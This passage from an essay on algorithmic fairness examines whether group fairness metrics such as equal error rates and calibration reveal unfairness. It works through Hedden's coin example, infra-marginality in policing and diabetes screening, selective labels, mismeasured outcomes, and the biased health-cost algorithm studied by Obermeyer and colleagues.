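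Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and the predictor violates ten of them. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because coins with a given score land heads at that rate in both rooms. The other measures differ between the rooms because most coins in room A are clear cases, while every coin in room B is close to a toss-up.

If this predictor is fair, none of the ten criteria it violates is necessary for fairness. Hedden adds that if it is perfectly fair, violating them does not even contribute to unfairness. It doesn't follow that a calibrated predictor must be fair, or that gaps between groups are uninformative. Hedden allows that such gaps may be *prima facie* evidence of unfairness.

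In this example, the gap might be evidence that somebody sorted people by their coins. If someone shuffled these 40 people into two rooms of 20, the chance that all the clear-cut coins would end up together is about 1 in 69 billion, so a visitor who saw that split would be right to suspect sorting. The visitor would have reason to suspect whoever filled the rooms, but not the predictor, because it reads the labels correctly either way.

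### The algorithm, the institution and the society

Someone who objects to a gap between groups may be making any of three claims. The algorithm is unfair if it gives people worse scores because of their group. The institution is unfair if it holds groups to different standards, unfairly chooses whom to score, or attaches unjustifiable consequences to the scores. The society is unjust if mistreatment explains why members of one group more often have the outcome, or the traits that predict it.

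Hedden's argument concerns the first claim. In a second version of the example, he replaces the coins with an accurate prediction about real people, such as whether they will default on a loan, and supposes that an unfair history gave them the features that predict default. He again assigns them to rooms at random. Despite that history and any gaps that appear between the rooms, the algorithm doesn't wrong anyone because of their room.

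Hedden acknowledges that rooms are not like races. Room membership has no history of oppression behind it, and it doesn't affect anyone's coin. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is always necessary for fairness. But someone could still defend the narrower claim that equal error rates are necessary when the groups are socially important. The coin example doesn't refute that claim, so the case against it has to come from real groups.

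### One threshold, different error rates

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a small example of the same thing in police searches. In it, white drivers are of two easily distinguished types, with either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband. For Black drivers, the chances are 1 percent and 50 percent. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10 percent, regardless of race, so their searches find contraband on 75 percent of the white drivers they search and 50 percent of the Black drivers.

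To turn this into error rates, give each group 1,000 drivers, of whom 100 are of the suspicious type.

| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, with contraband | 75 | 50 |
| Searched, without contraband | 25 | 50 |
| Not searched, with contraband | 9 | 9 |
| Not searched, without contraband | 891 | 891 |
| False positive rate | 25/916 = 2.7% | 50/941 = 5.3% |

Innocent Black drivers are about twice as likely to be searched, even though officers apply the same threshold to each group and search the same number of people from each.

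The margin is the point at which a decision could go either way. If officers apply one standard, the least suspicious driver they would search is equally suspicious in both groups. Hit rates and error rates also include people far from that point, so they depend on the whole distribution of risk. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of **infra-marginality**.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) applied the argument to algorithms. The paper's 2023 version adds a medical case, which uses a national health survey of about 15,000 adults to estimate diabetes risk among white and Asian Americans. The diabetes rate is 9 percent for white Americans and 11 percent for Asian Americans. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent, they test 67 percent of white people without diabetes and 79 percent of Asian people without it. To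 screen 75 percent of each group, doctors could lower the threshold to 1 percent for white patients and raise it to 2.2 percent for Asian patients. Some white people would then have blood tests that are not worth having, and some Asian people would miss tests they need.

So the narrower claim also fails, at least for screening. These groups are socially important and their false positive rates differ by 12 points, yet the doctors seem to be treating everyone properly. More generally, a theorem in the same paper shows that for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, the best single threshold violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. But the theorem is only about exact equality, so the gaps could be small.

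Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves that some gaps must reach a minimum size under two further conditions. The outcome rate must rise with the score, to the same extent in both groups, and so must the share of people who belong to the higher-base-rate group. COMPAS approximately meets both conditions. With Broward County's base rates, either the false negative rates must differ by a factor of at least 1.3 or the false positive rates must differ by a factor of at least 1.2. The actual factors were about 1.7 for false negatives and 2 for false positives.

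### Who benefits from the threshold?

A single threshold is easier to defend in diabetes screening than in detention, because people above the threshold benefit from the test, while a defendant gains nothing from going to jail. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that most violent criminals know their victims, so much of the benefit of detention goes to the defendant's own community.

In their Broward example, they suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which sets the threshold at a risk of 25 percent. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to detain white defendants whose risk is above 17 percent and Black defendants whose risk is above 31 percent. (The 2018 text gives these figures the other way round, but only this order would close the gap and fit the discussion that follows.) White defendants would face a threshold that is too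 strict, and Black communities would suffer from one that is too lenient.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects a similar argument by the legal scholar Aziz Huq. If an exam wrongly gives low grades to many well-prepared men, less-prepared men who never took it may benefit from weaker competition for jobs. Their gain doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. By the same reasoning, a safer neighbourhood doesn't compensate a harmless defendant for an unfair detention. Hellman seems right about compensation but doesn't establish that the detention was unfair, which depends on whether the court should have used another threshold.

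### Infra-marginality can also hide discrimination

A common test for police bias compares how often searches of different groups find contraband. A lower rate for minority drivers is taken as a sign that officers search them on weaker suspicion. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which this test would indicate bias against "red" drivers. In both, officers search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39 and 44 percent of those searches. In the first situation, officers search red drivers who seem at least 30 percent likely to have contraband, but the threshold for blue drivers is 35 percent, so red drivers do face discrimination. In the second, the threshold is still 30 percent for red drivers but only 25 percent for blue drivers, so the discrimination is against blue drivers.

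To separate such cases, Simoiu and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates search thresholds and risk distributions together. They applied it to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. In Raleigh, officers found contraband on 16 percent of the Black drivers they searched and 13 percent of the white drivers, which would normally suggest bias against white drivers. But the model estimated a lower search threshold for Black drivers, at 6 percent compared with 9 percent for white drivers. Across all the departments, the average thresholds were 7 percent for Black drivers and 15 percent for white drivers. These estimates depend on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, and Simoiu and colleagues say it is hard to be sure whether the model or the simple comparison of search success rates better describes Raleigh.

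The Raleigh evidence is relevant to the second of the three claims, that the institution is unfair. It also shows that the direction of a gap can mislead, because someone who looked only at hit rates would have tried to protect the wrong group.

Metrics can also mislead about the wider society. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that harsher policing of a group can lower its false positive rate. Suppose a county has 1,000 Black defendants who would not reoffend, and the court detains 300 of them, a false positive rate of 30 percent. Prosecutors then start to pursue minor drug offences, mostly against Black residents, which brings in another 500 Black defendants who would not reoffend. The court releases all 500. The false positive rate falls to 20 percent, although the court has treated nobody better and 500 more people have an arrest record.

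### Is calibration any better?

Calibration survived the coin example, and Hedden thinks it may be a real condition of fairness.

In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffend about 55 percent of the time and men with the same score about 65 percent, according to the 2023 version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper. The score doesn't take sex into account, so a court that used the same cut-off for everyone would hold women to a stricter standard. This gap is good evidence for the first claim, that the algorithm is unfair. But the remedy is a better prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues want a metric to reveal when better prediction is not enough.

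A calibrated score can still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and scores everyone by zip code alone. If Black and white residents of each zip code default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. But a Black applicant with excellent credit who lives in a high-default area gets the same poor score as everyone else there.

Some philosophers also doubt that calibration is a matter of fairness. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias. Hellman says that predictive accuracy concerns what an official should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what the official should do.

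### A gap as a reason to investigate

Another of Hellman's exam examples shows that grades can be about equally accurate for two groups while the errors favor one of them. Among both women and men, about 75 percent of students who get an A are prepared, and about 70 percent of those who get a C are unprepared. Yet 22 of the 38 prepared men get a C, compared with 6 of the 66 prepared women, and 20 of the 34 unprepared women get an A, compared with 5 of the 62 unprepared men.

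Hellman would compare the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. The legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer is a judgment about how to weigh the two errors. A court that applied the maxim only to white defendants would discriminate. In Broward County, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which looks like a similar double standard.

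Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead. The maxim applies to people against whom the evidence is equally strong, whereas error rates cover everyone, including those with much stronger or weaker evidence against them. An unequal ratio is therefore not unfair in itself, but it does suggest unfairness when the group was mistreated in the past. The data may be inaccurate in a way that disadvantages the group, or they may be accurate and the algorithm may compound an earlier injustice. For example, a parole board might keep someone in prison because they were abused as a child and victims of child abuse reoffend more often.

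A gap between groups is evidence of unfairness only to the extent that it is more likely when the algorithm is unfair than when it is fair. Unequal base rates usually produce gaps even in a well-built algorithm, so a gap alone is very weak evidence that the algorithm is unfair.

But Hellman's argument depends on the stakes as well as on how surprising the gap is. A difference in error rates raises the stakes because it shows who bears the consequences if the data are wrong or reflect an earlier injustice. That gives an institution more reason to spend money checking its records, even if the gap is not new evidence about their accuracy. Her argument applies to all three claims, but most strongly to those about the institution that relies on the data and the society that produced them.

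### Defences of the group criteria

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi. They argue that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

Defendants differ from the coins because no label gives a defendant's own chance of reoffending, and their scores reflect what happened to other people with similar records. If the designers record traits that distinguish safe from dangerous people in one group but not in another, safe members of the second group may be worse off because of that choice. A defender of equalized odds, another name for separation, could say that the criterion was meant for these cases.

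This seems to me a good reason to doubt that the coin example applies to courts, but it doesn't justify requiring equalized odds in general. Diabetes scores also come from other people's data, and equalising their error rates would harm patients. A high false positive rate for one group doesn't show that the designers chose worse predictors for that group. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent reoffending, the scores ranked Black defendants correctly 76 percent of the time and white defendants 75 percent. When they deliberately made the scores less accurate for Black defendants, the groups' false positive rates became equal only once the scores ranked Black defendants correctly 57 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A court using those scores would have chosen which Black defendants to detain largely at random instead of by risk.

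Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, propose a different use for group fairness criteria. A theory of distributive justice describes how benefits and harms should fall on individuals. For pretrial release, one might hold that every harmless defendant should go free. If a court achieved this, the criteria would have nothing left to test. Since real systems make mistakes, Hertweck and colleagues would also ask how the departures from the ideal are spread across groups. They call it a structural injustice when these departures fall unfairly on one group, and group fairness criteria test for it.

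On this view, a gap in false positive rates matters even if the algorithm is as good as it can be, because those rates measure how often harmless members of each group receive less than justice requires. This defence helps Mitchell and colleagues the most, but it still needs an account of when a distribution of errors is unfair. Equality is one possible standard, and Hertweck and colleagues explain why it isn't always the right one. If ten people each need five units of food to survive and there are only 40 units, equal shares give each person four and everyone dies. Another standard would be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, even if a gap remained. Hertweck and colleagues also warn practitioners not to treat a satisfied criterion as proof of justice.

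### What the case for reform needs

Mitchell and colleagues' argument depends on a fault in the institution or society that would remain even if the predictions were as good as possible. They don't need the first claim, that the algorithm is faulty, because the obvious response would be to fix it.

Hedden agrees with them more than his conclusion about the ten criteria might suggest. He compares algorithms to congestion charges, which reduce traffic but take a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. A city could exempt poor drivers, but it might do better to keep the charge and lower their income tax. Similarly, a society could keep an accurate algorithm and reform its criminal justice system, pay reparations, or change how officials act on the scores. His argument supports looking beyond prediction, but he denies that an error-rate gap proves the need to do so.

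Proof that a gap is unfair has to come from other evidence. In Raleigh, that would be evidence about search thresholds, and in a parole case, evidence about why some people have a higher risk. But a fairness metric can help measure the harm. If the records are sound, a false positive rate shows how many harmless people a court detains because of its imperfect predictions, which a difference in arrest rates doesn't show. That number can make reform more urgent, but it doesn't identify which reform is right.

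Hedden also recognises that the people who control an algorithm often cannot make the better reform. A company that sells risk scores cannot change the tax code, and a local agency may need national legislation that will never pass. He accepts that in some of these cases there is good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is itself fair.

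## What do metrics miss when the data are unrepresentative or mismeasured?

Hedden's coins came with accurate labels, but a court has only police and court records about some of the people it has dealt with. It uses these records both to build a model and to check whether the model treats groups alike, so a fault in the records affects both the model and the check.

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish the world according to the data, the world as it is, and the world as it should and could be. Societal bias is the gap between the world as it is and the world as it should and could be, and it would remain even if the records were perfect. Statistical bias is the gap between the data and the world as it is, and it has two sources. The sample may leave out some of the people the model will score, or the records may be wrong about the people they include. Fairness metrics usually detect neither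 problem, because they are all calculated from recorded outcomes and decisions.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a county trains a model on data about the 1,000 people arrested there last year. Judges released 700 of them and jailed the other 300 until trial. The county knows which of the 700 missed court or were arrested again. The 300 could do neither, so their outcomes are unknown, and developers usually drop such cases. The county then trains its model only on the 700 people whom judges released because they seemed safe, but applies it to everyone the police arrest.

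This is the problem of selective labels, which Lakkaraju and colleagues studied in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. Doctors have long known it as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart diagnosis, cites work from 1983 on tests whose accuracy is known only for patients selected for a definitive examination. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem is likely wherever past decisions screened people in or out.

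A real bank with the loans in the first section's table would know that borrowers repaid 450 of its 500 loans, but not whether the 500 refused applicants would have repaid. If none of them would have, the bank approved everyone who would have repaid, and its true positive rate is 100 percent. If all of them would have, the rate is 450 out of 950, or 47 percent. The false positive rate could be anywhere from 9 to 100 percent. Without further assumptions, the bank cannot tell from its own records whether two groups have equal error rates.

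*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends this approach by considering every possible value of the unobserved outcomes instead of a single guess. It also warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

A bank that sees repayment only for the applicants it accepted can still compute some fairness metrics. Demographic parity needs no outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, and the bank knows the positive predictive value of its past decisions because it can count how many of its borrowers repaid. But the false omission rate concerns only refused applicants, and separation requires grouping all applicants by outcome. So the metrics that an institution can compute most easily don't measure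 how the people it turned away would have fared.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Each remedy for selective labels replaces the missing information with an assumption.

The most common assumption is that outcomes are **missing at random**, so released people can stand in for detained people with the same recorded covariates. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, judges release 80 of them, and police rearrest 16 of the 80. Under this assumption, 4 of the 20 detained defendants would also have been rearrested if released. This estimate is reasonable only if the judges used no information that predicts rearrest but is missing from the records. A judge might violate the assumption by releasing a defendant because his employer came to the hearing to vouch for him.

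If judges never release people with a certain combination of charges and prior arrests, the county has no outcomes for anyone like them. A developer can **extrapolate** by fitting the model to released defendants and applying it to those who were never released, hoping that the same pattern holds. But models can perform poorly on such unfamiliar cases.

Another option is to **trust past decisions**. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose filling in missing outcomes for cases where human experts consistently agree. In the bail example, a developer would record the defendants whom no judge releases as people who would have been rearrested. This makes sense if the judges agree because they can recognize who is likely to be rearrested, but it would preserve any prejudice they all share. Mitchell and colleagues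 consider the assumptions behind both this method and extrapolation convenient for the modeller but unlikely to hold.

Lakkaraju and colleagues instead **compare lenient and strict judges**. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 cases to each of two judges, and one releases 90 defendants while the other releases 70. To test a model at the strict judge's release rate, an evaluator takes the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and removes the 20 the model scores as riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are known because they were all released. If 7 of them were rearrested, compared with 10 of the 70 released by the strict judge, the model seems to do better while releasing just as many people.

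The two caseloads are comparable only if cases are randomly assigned to judges. The evaluator must also assume that the model would have detained roughly the same 10 people as the lenient judge. The method cannot evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge, so it cannot be used for defendants whom every judge detains.

A judge who is stricter on average is not necessarily stricter with everyone, which can be a problem for studies that use differences between judges to estimate the effects of their decisions. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with 600 negligent and 400 careful people. One judge finds 59 percent of all of them liable but only 5 percent of the careful ones. Another finds 51 percent liable overall, including 45 percent of the careful ones.

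The most direct remedy is to gather the missing outcomes. A bank could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. Chouldechova and Roth (2020), in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, call this exploration, and ask whether some groups would bear more than their share of the burden. A bank can probably afford some extra defaults, but a court would have to release people it believed to be dangerous.

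*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared several models that predict missed court dates, and several ways of treating defendants whose outcomes were unclear because of interventions such as detention. The treatment of those cases affected the results at least as much as the choice of model, and every method relied on unverifiable assumptions. Statistical methods are improving, though. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour, one of the review's five authors, welcomes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that replaces some current rules of thumb with more rigorous estimates.

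### A model made fair on the wrong sample

When a sample is unrepresentative, a fairness adjustment can create unfairness. In an invented example, 300 long-term residents and 300 recent immigrants apply for loans, and all of them would repay. Each group is spread evenly across three bands of credit score. The bank used to approve all of the residents, but only the immigrants with high scores and half of those with middling scores.

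| Applicants who would repay | Residents, all | Residents, in the data | Immigrants, all | Immigrants, in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle score | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Low score | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 300 | 150 |

A new manager decides to approve everyone with a high or middle score. The actual true positive rate is then 200 out of 300, or 67 percent, in both groups. But in the bank's data it is 67 percent for residents and 100 percent for immigrants, so the rule appears to favour immigrants. To equalise the rates, the manager raises the immigrants' cut-off and approves only those with high scores. The rate in the data is now 67 percent for both groups, but the actual rate for immigrants has fallen to 33 percent.

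Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the remaining gap residual unfairness and trace it to "disparate benefit of the doubt", which occurs when an institution screens one group more strictly than another before people enter the data. They prove that, under certain conditions on the score distributions, a model adjusted to equalize true positive rates on the screened data will again disadvantage the more strictly screened group. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the adjusted model's cut-off for the disadvantaged group was higher than it needed to be, whatever cut-off it set for the advantaged group.

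Their remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of people the data underrepresent. In the loan example, each of the 50 immigrants with a middle score would count twice. The immigrants' measured true positive rate under the adjusted rule would be 50 percent, which is enough to reveal a problem. But weighting cannot restore the low-score band, because there is nobody in it to weight. The method also assumes that outcomes are missing at random.

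Kallus and Zhou tested the argument on records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon illegally and adjusted it so that, among the people stopped, it targeted 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the racial make-up of the city's precincts. The rate stayed at 11 percent for white people but rose to 14 percent for Black people, 15 percent for Black Hispanic people and 20 percent for white Hispanic people.

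These figures are better as an illustration than as estimates for the city, because Kallus and Zhou had to assume that, within each race and precinct, residents in general would show the same reasons for suspicion as the people officers stopped. That assumption is hard to believe, since officers are supposed to stop people for those reasons.

Biased records can also have the opposite effect. Rambachan and Roth (2020), using data from the same programme, show that a model may favour the group that officers discriminated against. If officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion, fewer of those searches will find anything, and a model trained on the searches will treat Black pedestrians as lower risk. The two results differ because Kallus and Zhou assume that the recorded covariates explain who entered the data, so the scores themselves are right. The reversal happens when officers act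 on suspicions that are missing from the data. An auditor who knows only that past decisions were biased therefore cannot tell which group a new model will disadvantage.

### When help changes the outcome

Unlike detention, which hides an outcome, a support programme may change it. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes a school that uses a model to decide who should get tutoring before an exam. Everyone who is tutored passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend.

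Suppose the class has 20 boys and 20 girls, and 10 of each would fail without help. The model flags exactly these 20 students. The 10 boys get tutoring and pass, and the 10 girls fail. In the exam records, all 20 boys passed and the model had flagged half of them, so their false positive rate is 50 percent. The model flagged none of the 10 girls who passed, so the girls' rate is zero. The model looks biased against boys, although it correctly predicted who would fail without help.

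Coston and colleagues would compare error rates using Y⁰, the outcome each person would have had without help. By that standard, both false positive rates are zero. Since nobody observes Y⁰ for people who got help, it has to be estimated. Let T be 1 for people who got help and 0 for the rest, π the probability of getting help given the covariates, and s₀ a model's prediction of the outcome without help. The estimate for each person is

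s₀ + (1 − T)/(1 − π) × (Y − s₀).

This estimate equals the prediction for people who got help. For the others, it adds the prediction's error, weighted more heavily for people who resemble those who got help. Averaged over many people, the estimates are reliable if either π or s₀ comes from a correct model. But the covariates must include everything that influenced both who got help and the outcome, and no test can confirm that they do.

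The method made a large difference for more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A conventional model learned from what happened after each call, so it rated families as low-risk if an investigation had helped them. If the county had used this model to choose which half of the calls to investigate, it would have missed nearly half of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home. A model that predicted the risk if there were no investigation would have caught 73 percent of them. The conventional check also suggested that this second model was poorly calibrated by race, because Black families had been investigated more often, which lowered their recorded risk. The corrected check found that the model was well calibrated.

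In a simulation, Coston and colleagues applied a standard method for equalising error rates to a model that was already fair by the Y⁰ standard. The method equalised the recorded rates but created a gap in the true ones. The average false negative rate rose from 50 percent in both groups to 64 percent in the group that had received less help in the past and 58 percent in the other.

### When arrests stand in for crimes

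Even when everyone is in the data and nobody's outcome is missing, the outcome may be recorded wrongly. Suppose two districts, East and West, each have 1,000 residents, 300 of whom commit an offence. Police arrest 60 percent of the offenders in East and 30 percent in West, so the data record 180 offenders in East and 90 in West. Error that is worse for one group than another is called differential measurement error.

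In each district, a risk tool flags 200 people, including 150 of the 300 offenders, and being flagged doesn't change anyone's chance of arrest. The tool treats the districts identically. But an auditor who counts arrests will find that 90 of the flagged people in East were arrested, compared with only 45 in West.

The same records could have come from a real difference in crime. If West had only 150 offenders, 75 of them flagged, and police arrested 60 percent of offenders in both districts, the auditor would see the same numbers.

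| | Measured from arrests | True, if policing differs | True, if offending differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value, East | 45% | 75% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value, West | 22.5% | 75% | 37.5% |
| False positive rate, East | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| False positive rate, West | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| True positive rate, both districts | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The auditor cannot tell from the metrics in the first column which explanation is right. If policing differs, the county should look at where it sends patrols and how officers decide whom to arrest. If offending differs, it might put more money into drug treatment or jobs in East. But if the real difference is in policing, spending that money in East would neglect West, which has just as many offenders. So even if Mitchell and colleagues are right that metrics can illustrate the need for a different world, an auditor relying on mismeasured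 data can misidentify what needs to change.

Outside evidence, such as surveys of crime victims or records of police patrols, might settle the question. Chouldechova and Roth conclude that correcting biased data generally requires either knowing how the measurement is biased or judging what unbiased data would look like.

Adding more data of the same kind may even make matters worse. A model that uses residents' district will give the average East resident a score of 18 percent and the average West resident 9 percent. This makes its predictions of arrest more accurate, but if policing explains the gap, it makes its predictions of crime less accurate. For this kind of reason, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common advice to give a model every available variable.

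Errors in the covariates are easier to detect than errors in the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues note that credit histories often count only loans from formal institutions, which understates the record of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally. If a bank lends to some of these immigrants, it will notice that they repay more often than their scores predict, which is a failure of calibration within groups. Checking calibration does not reveal errors in the outcome this way, because it compares the scores with the mismeasured outcome itself.

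### Health costs as a measure of need

One of the clearest cases of a badly chosen outcome comes from American hospitals' care programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex health needs. Hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide who should get a place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used one at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. Those above the 55th were referred to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

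The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Its cost predictions were close to calibrated. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then ran the same kind of test with health as the outcome. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses may miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The explanation was that Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in medical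 care.

The hospital's cost figures were accurate. The mismeasurement arose only when the hospital used cost as a proxy for need, and the error was larger for Black patients. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost reliably measures how much care people use.

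Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on admissions to the programme by simulating a change in who qualified. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available to any algorithm in advance, so a better model would not achieve this widely quoted figure.

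A second experiment gives a more realistic idea. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data and changed only the outcome.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
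| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The patients selected by each model accounted for broadly similar shares of cost and illness, but the share who were Black nearly doubled from one model to another. Doctors' discretion had done much less to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores.

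The algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The developer and the researchers then tried predicting an outcome that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They began an unpaid collaboration to build the change into a later version of the product. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers also offered free help with other health care algorithms.

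Within days, on 25 October 2019, New York's financial regulator and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the product, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. In the letter, they called the results "unlawful in New York", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. In July 2024 the financial regulator told insurers to test the AI and outside data they use for underwriting and pricing. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that if a test shows a disproportionate effect on a demographic group, the insurer must look for a less biased alternative.

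This case partly supports and partly weakens Mitchell and colleagues' claim. Researchers with access to medical records used a fairness metric to expose a serious injustice, but only after choosing a different outcome to measure. Changing the prediction could then remove most of the measured bias and get more Black patients into the programme, but the barriers that kept their spending low would remain for everyone outside it.

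### Is violent rearrest a better outcome?

Criminal justice has no measure as direct as a blood test, but a court can choose which arrests to predict. Some researchers prefer to predict arrests for violence rather than arrests of any kind. Chouldechova and Roth think that arrest data are especially likely to be skewed for drug crimes, which officers often discover only where they patrol. An assault usually has a victim who can report it. If East and West each had 50 violent offenders and police arrested 30 in one district and 25 in the other, the recorded rates would differ by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2.

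Skeem and Lowenkamp's comparison of violent arrests with victims' reports supports this view, but a match in the overall racial make-up doesn't guarantee that a particular police force solves violent crimes equally often for every group. Mitchell and colleagues also object that even a perfect measure of crime would reflect unjust conditions and contested decisions about what counts as a crime.

The change also has drawbacks. Judges may reasonably care about burglary or missed court dates, which a model of violence does not predict. Violent rearrest is rare enough that most warnings are false, as with New Jersey's violence flag. The model may still use earlier arrests for drugs or minor offences as covariates, although if violent arrests were recorded evenly, poor calibration would reveal that problem.

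Courts could still use arrests for violent offences as a check on other metrics. If the gap between groups is large for all arrests but much smaller for violent offences, uneven policing becomes a more plausible explanation. This wouldn't prove it, because the groups might commit drug offences at different rates but violent offences at nearly the same rate.

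## Can accurate data still carry injustice into decisions?

Accurate data can still lead to unjust decisions if the facts they record are unjust. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a lender that has representative, accurate data on applicants' incomes in a society where employers pay women less. A model trained on these data will tend to give women less credit, so the lender passes on a disadvantage that began with employers.

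### Three worlds

In Mitchell and colleagues' framework of three worlds, better data bring the records closer to the world as it is, but they don't bring that world closer to the world as it should and could be.

Suppose that women and men do the same work, but men earn $50,000 on average and women $40,000. A bank's files put women's average at $36,000 because they miss income from second jobs. Auditing the files would shrink the recorded gap from $14,000 to $10,000, and a larger sample would measure the $10,000 more precisely. Neither would close the remaining gap, because employers set the wages. Pay data also can't establish that the gap should be zero, which is a moral judgement. Mitchell and colleagues compare the world as it is with the world "as it should and could be", so equal pay must also be achievable.

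England's exam regulator ran into both kinds of problem in 2020, when the pandemic prevented students from sitting their A-levels. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) describes how an algorithm fitted predicted grades to each school's past results, which capped the marks of strong students at historically weak schools. After a public outcry, officials raised marks to match teachers' predictions. That fixed the technical fault, but no correction to the grades could change the unequal access to good teaching and tutoring that had led to weaker results at some schools.

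Lawmakers and developers sometimes remove accurate data because they think people should have to answer for their past for only a limited time. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and Mitchell and colleagues mention a pretrial tool that stopped counting old missed court dates. The removed records may still predict whether someone will default on a loan or miss court.

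Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) point out in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that Mitchell and colleagues never define the "world as it should and could be". That world need not treat all groups alike. For example, a just health service might spend more on screening a population in which a genetic disease is more common.

### What a perfect predictor would leave in place

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans and, because of unequal pay, 600 of the men and 400 of the women would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 1,000 people. Both groups have false positive and false negative rates of zero, and everyone who gets a loan repays it. The model therefore satisfies separation and sufficiency, but women get a third fewer loans than men.

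Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility theorem has two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call "two very different utopias". If base rates were equal, women would be as able to repay as men, whereas with perfect prediction, low pay would still push some women into default and the bank would know which ones.

Wachter and colleagues sort fairness metrics by whether a perfect predictor of the recorded outcomes would always satisfy them. They call the metrics that meet this condition "bias preserving" and the rest "bias transforming". Of 20 metrics in a 2018 survey of the field, 13 are bias preserving.

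| Metric | Does a perfect predictor always satisfy it? | What its user takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, sufficiency, calibration, equal accuracy | Yes | The recorded outcomes and the conditions that produced them |
| Unawareness | Only if it can predict perfectly without using the group | Group differences in all other covariates |
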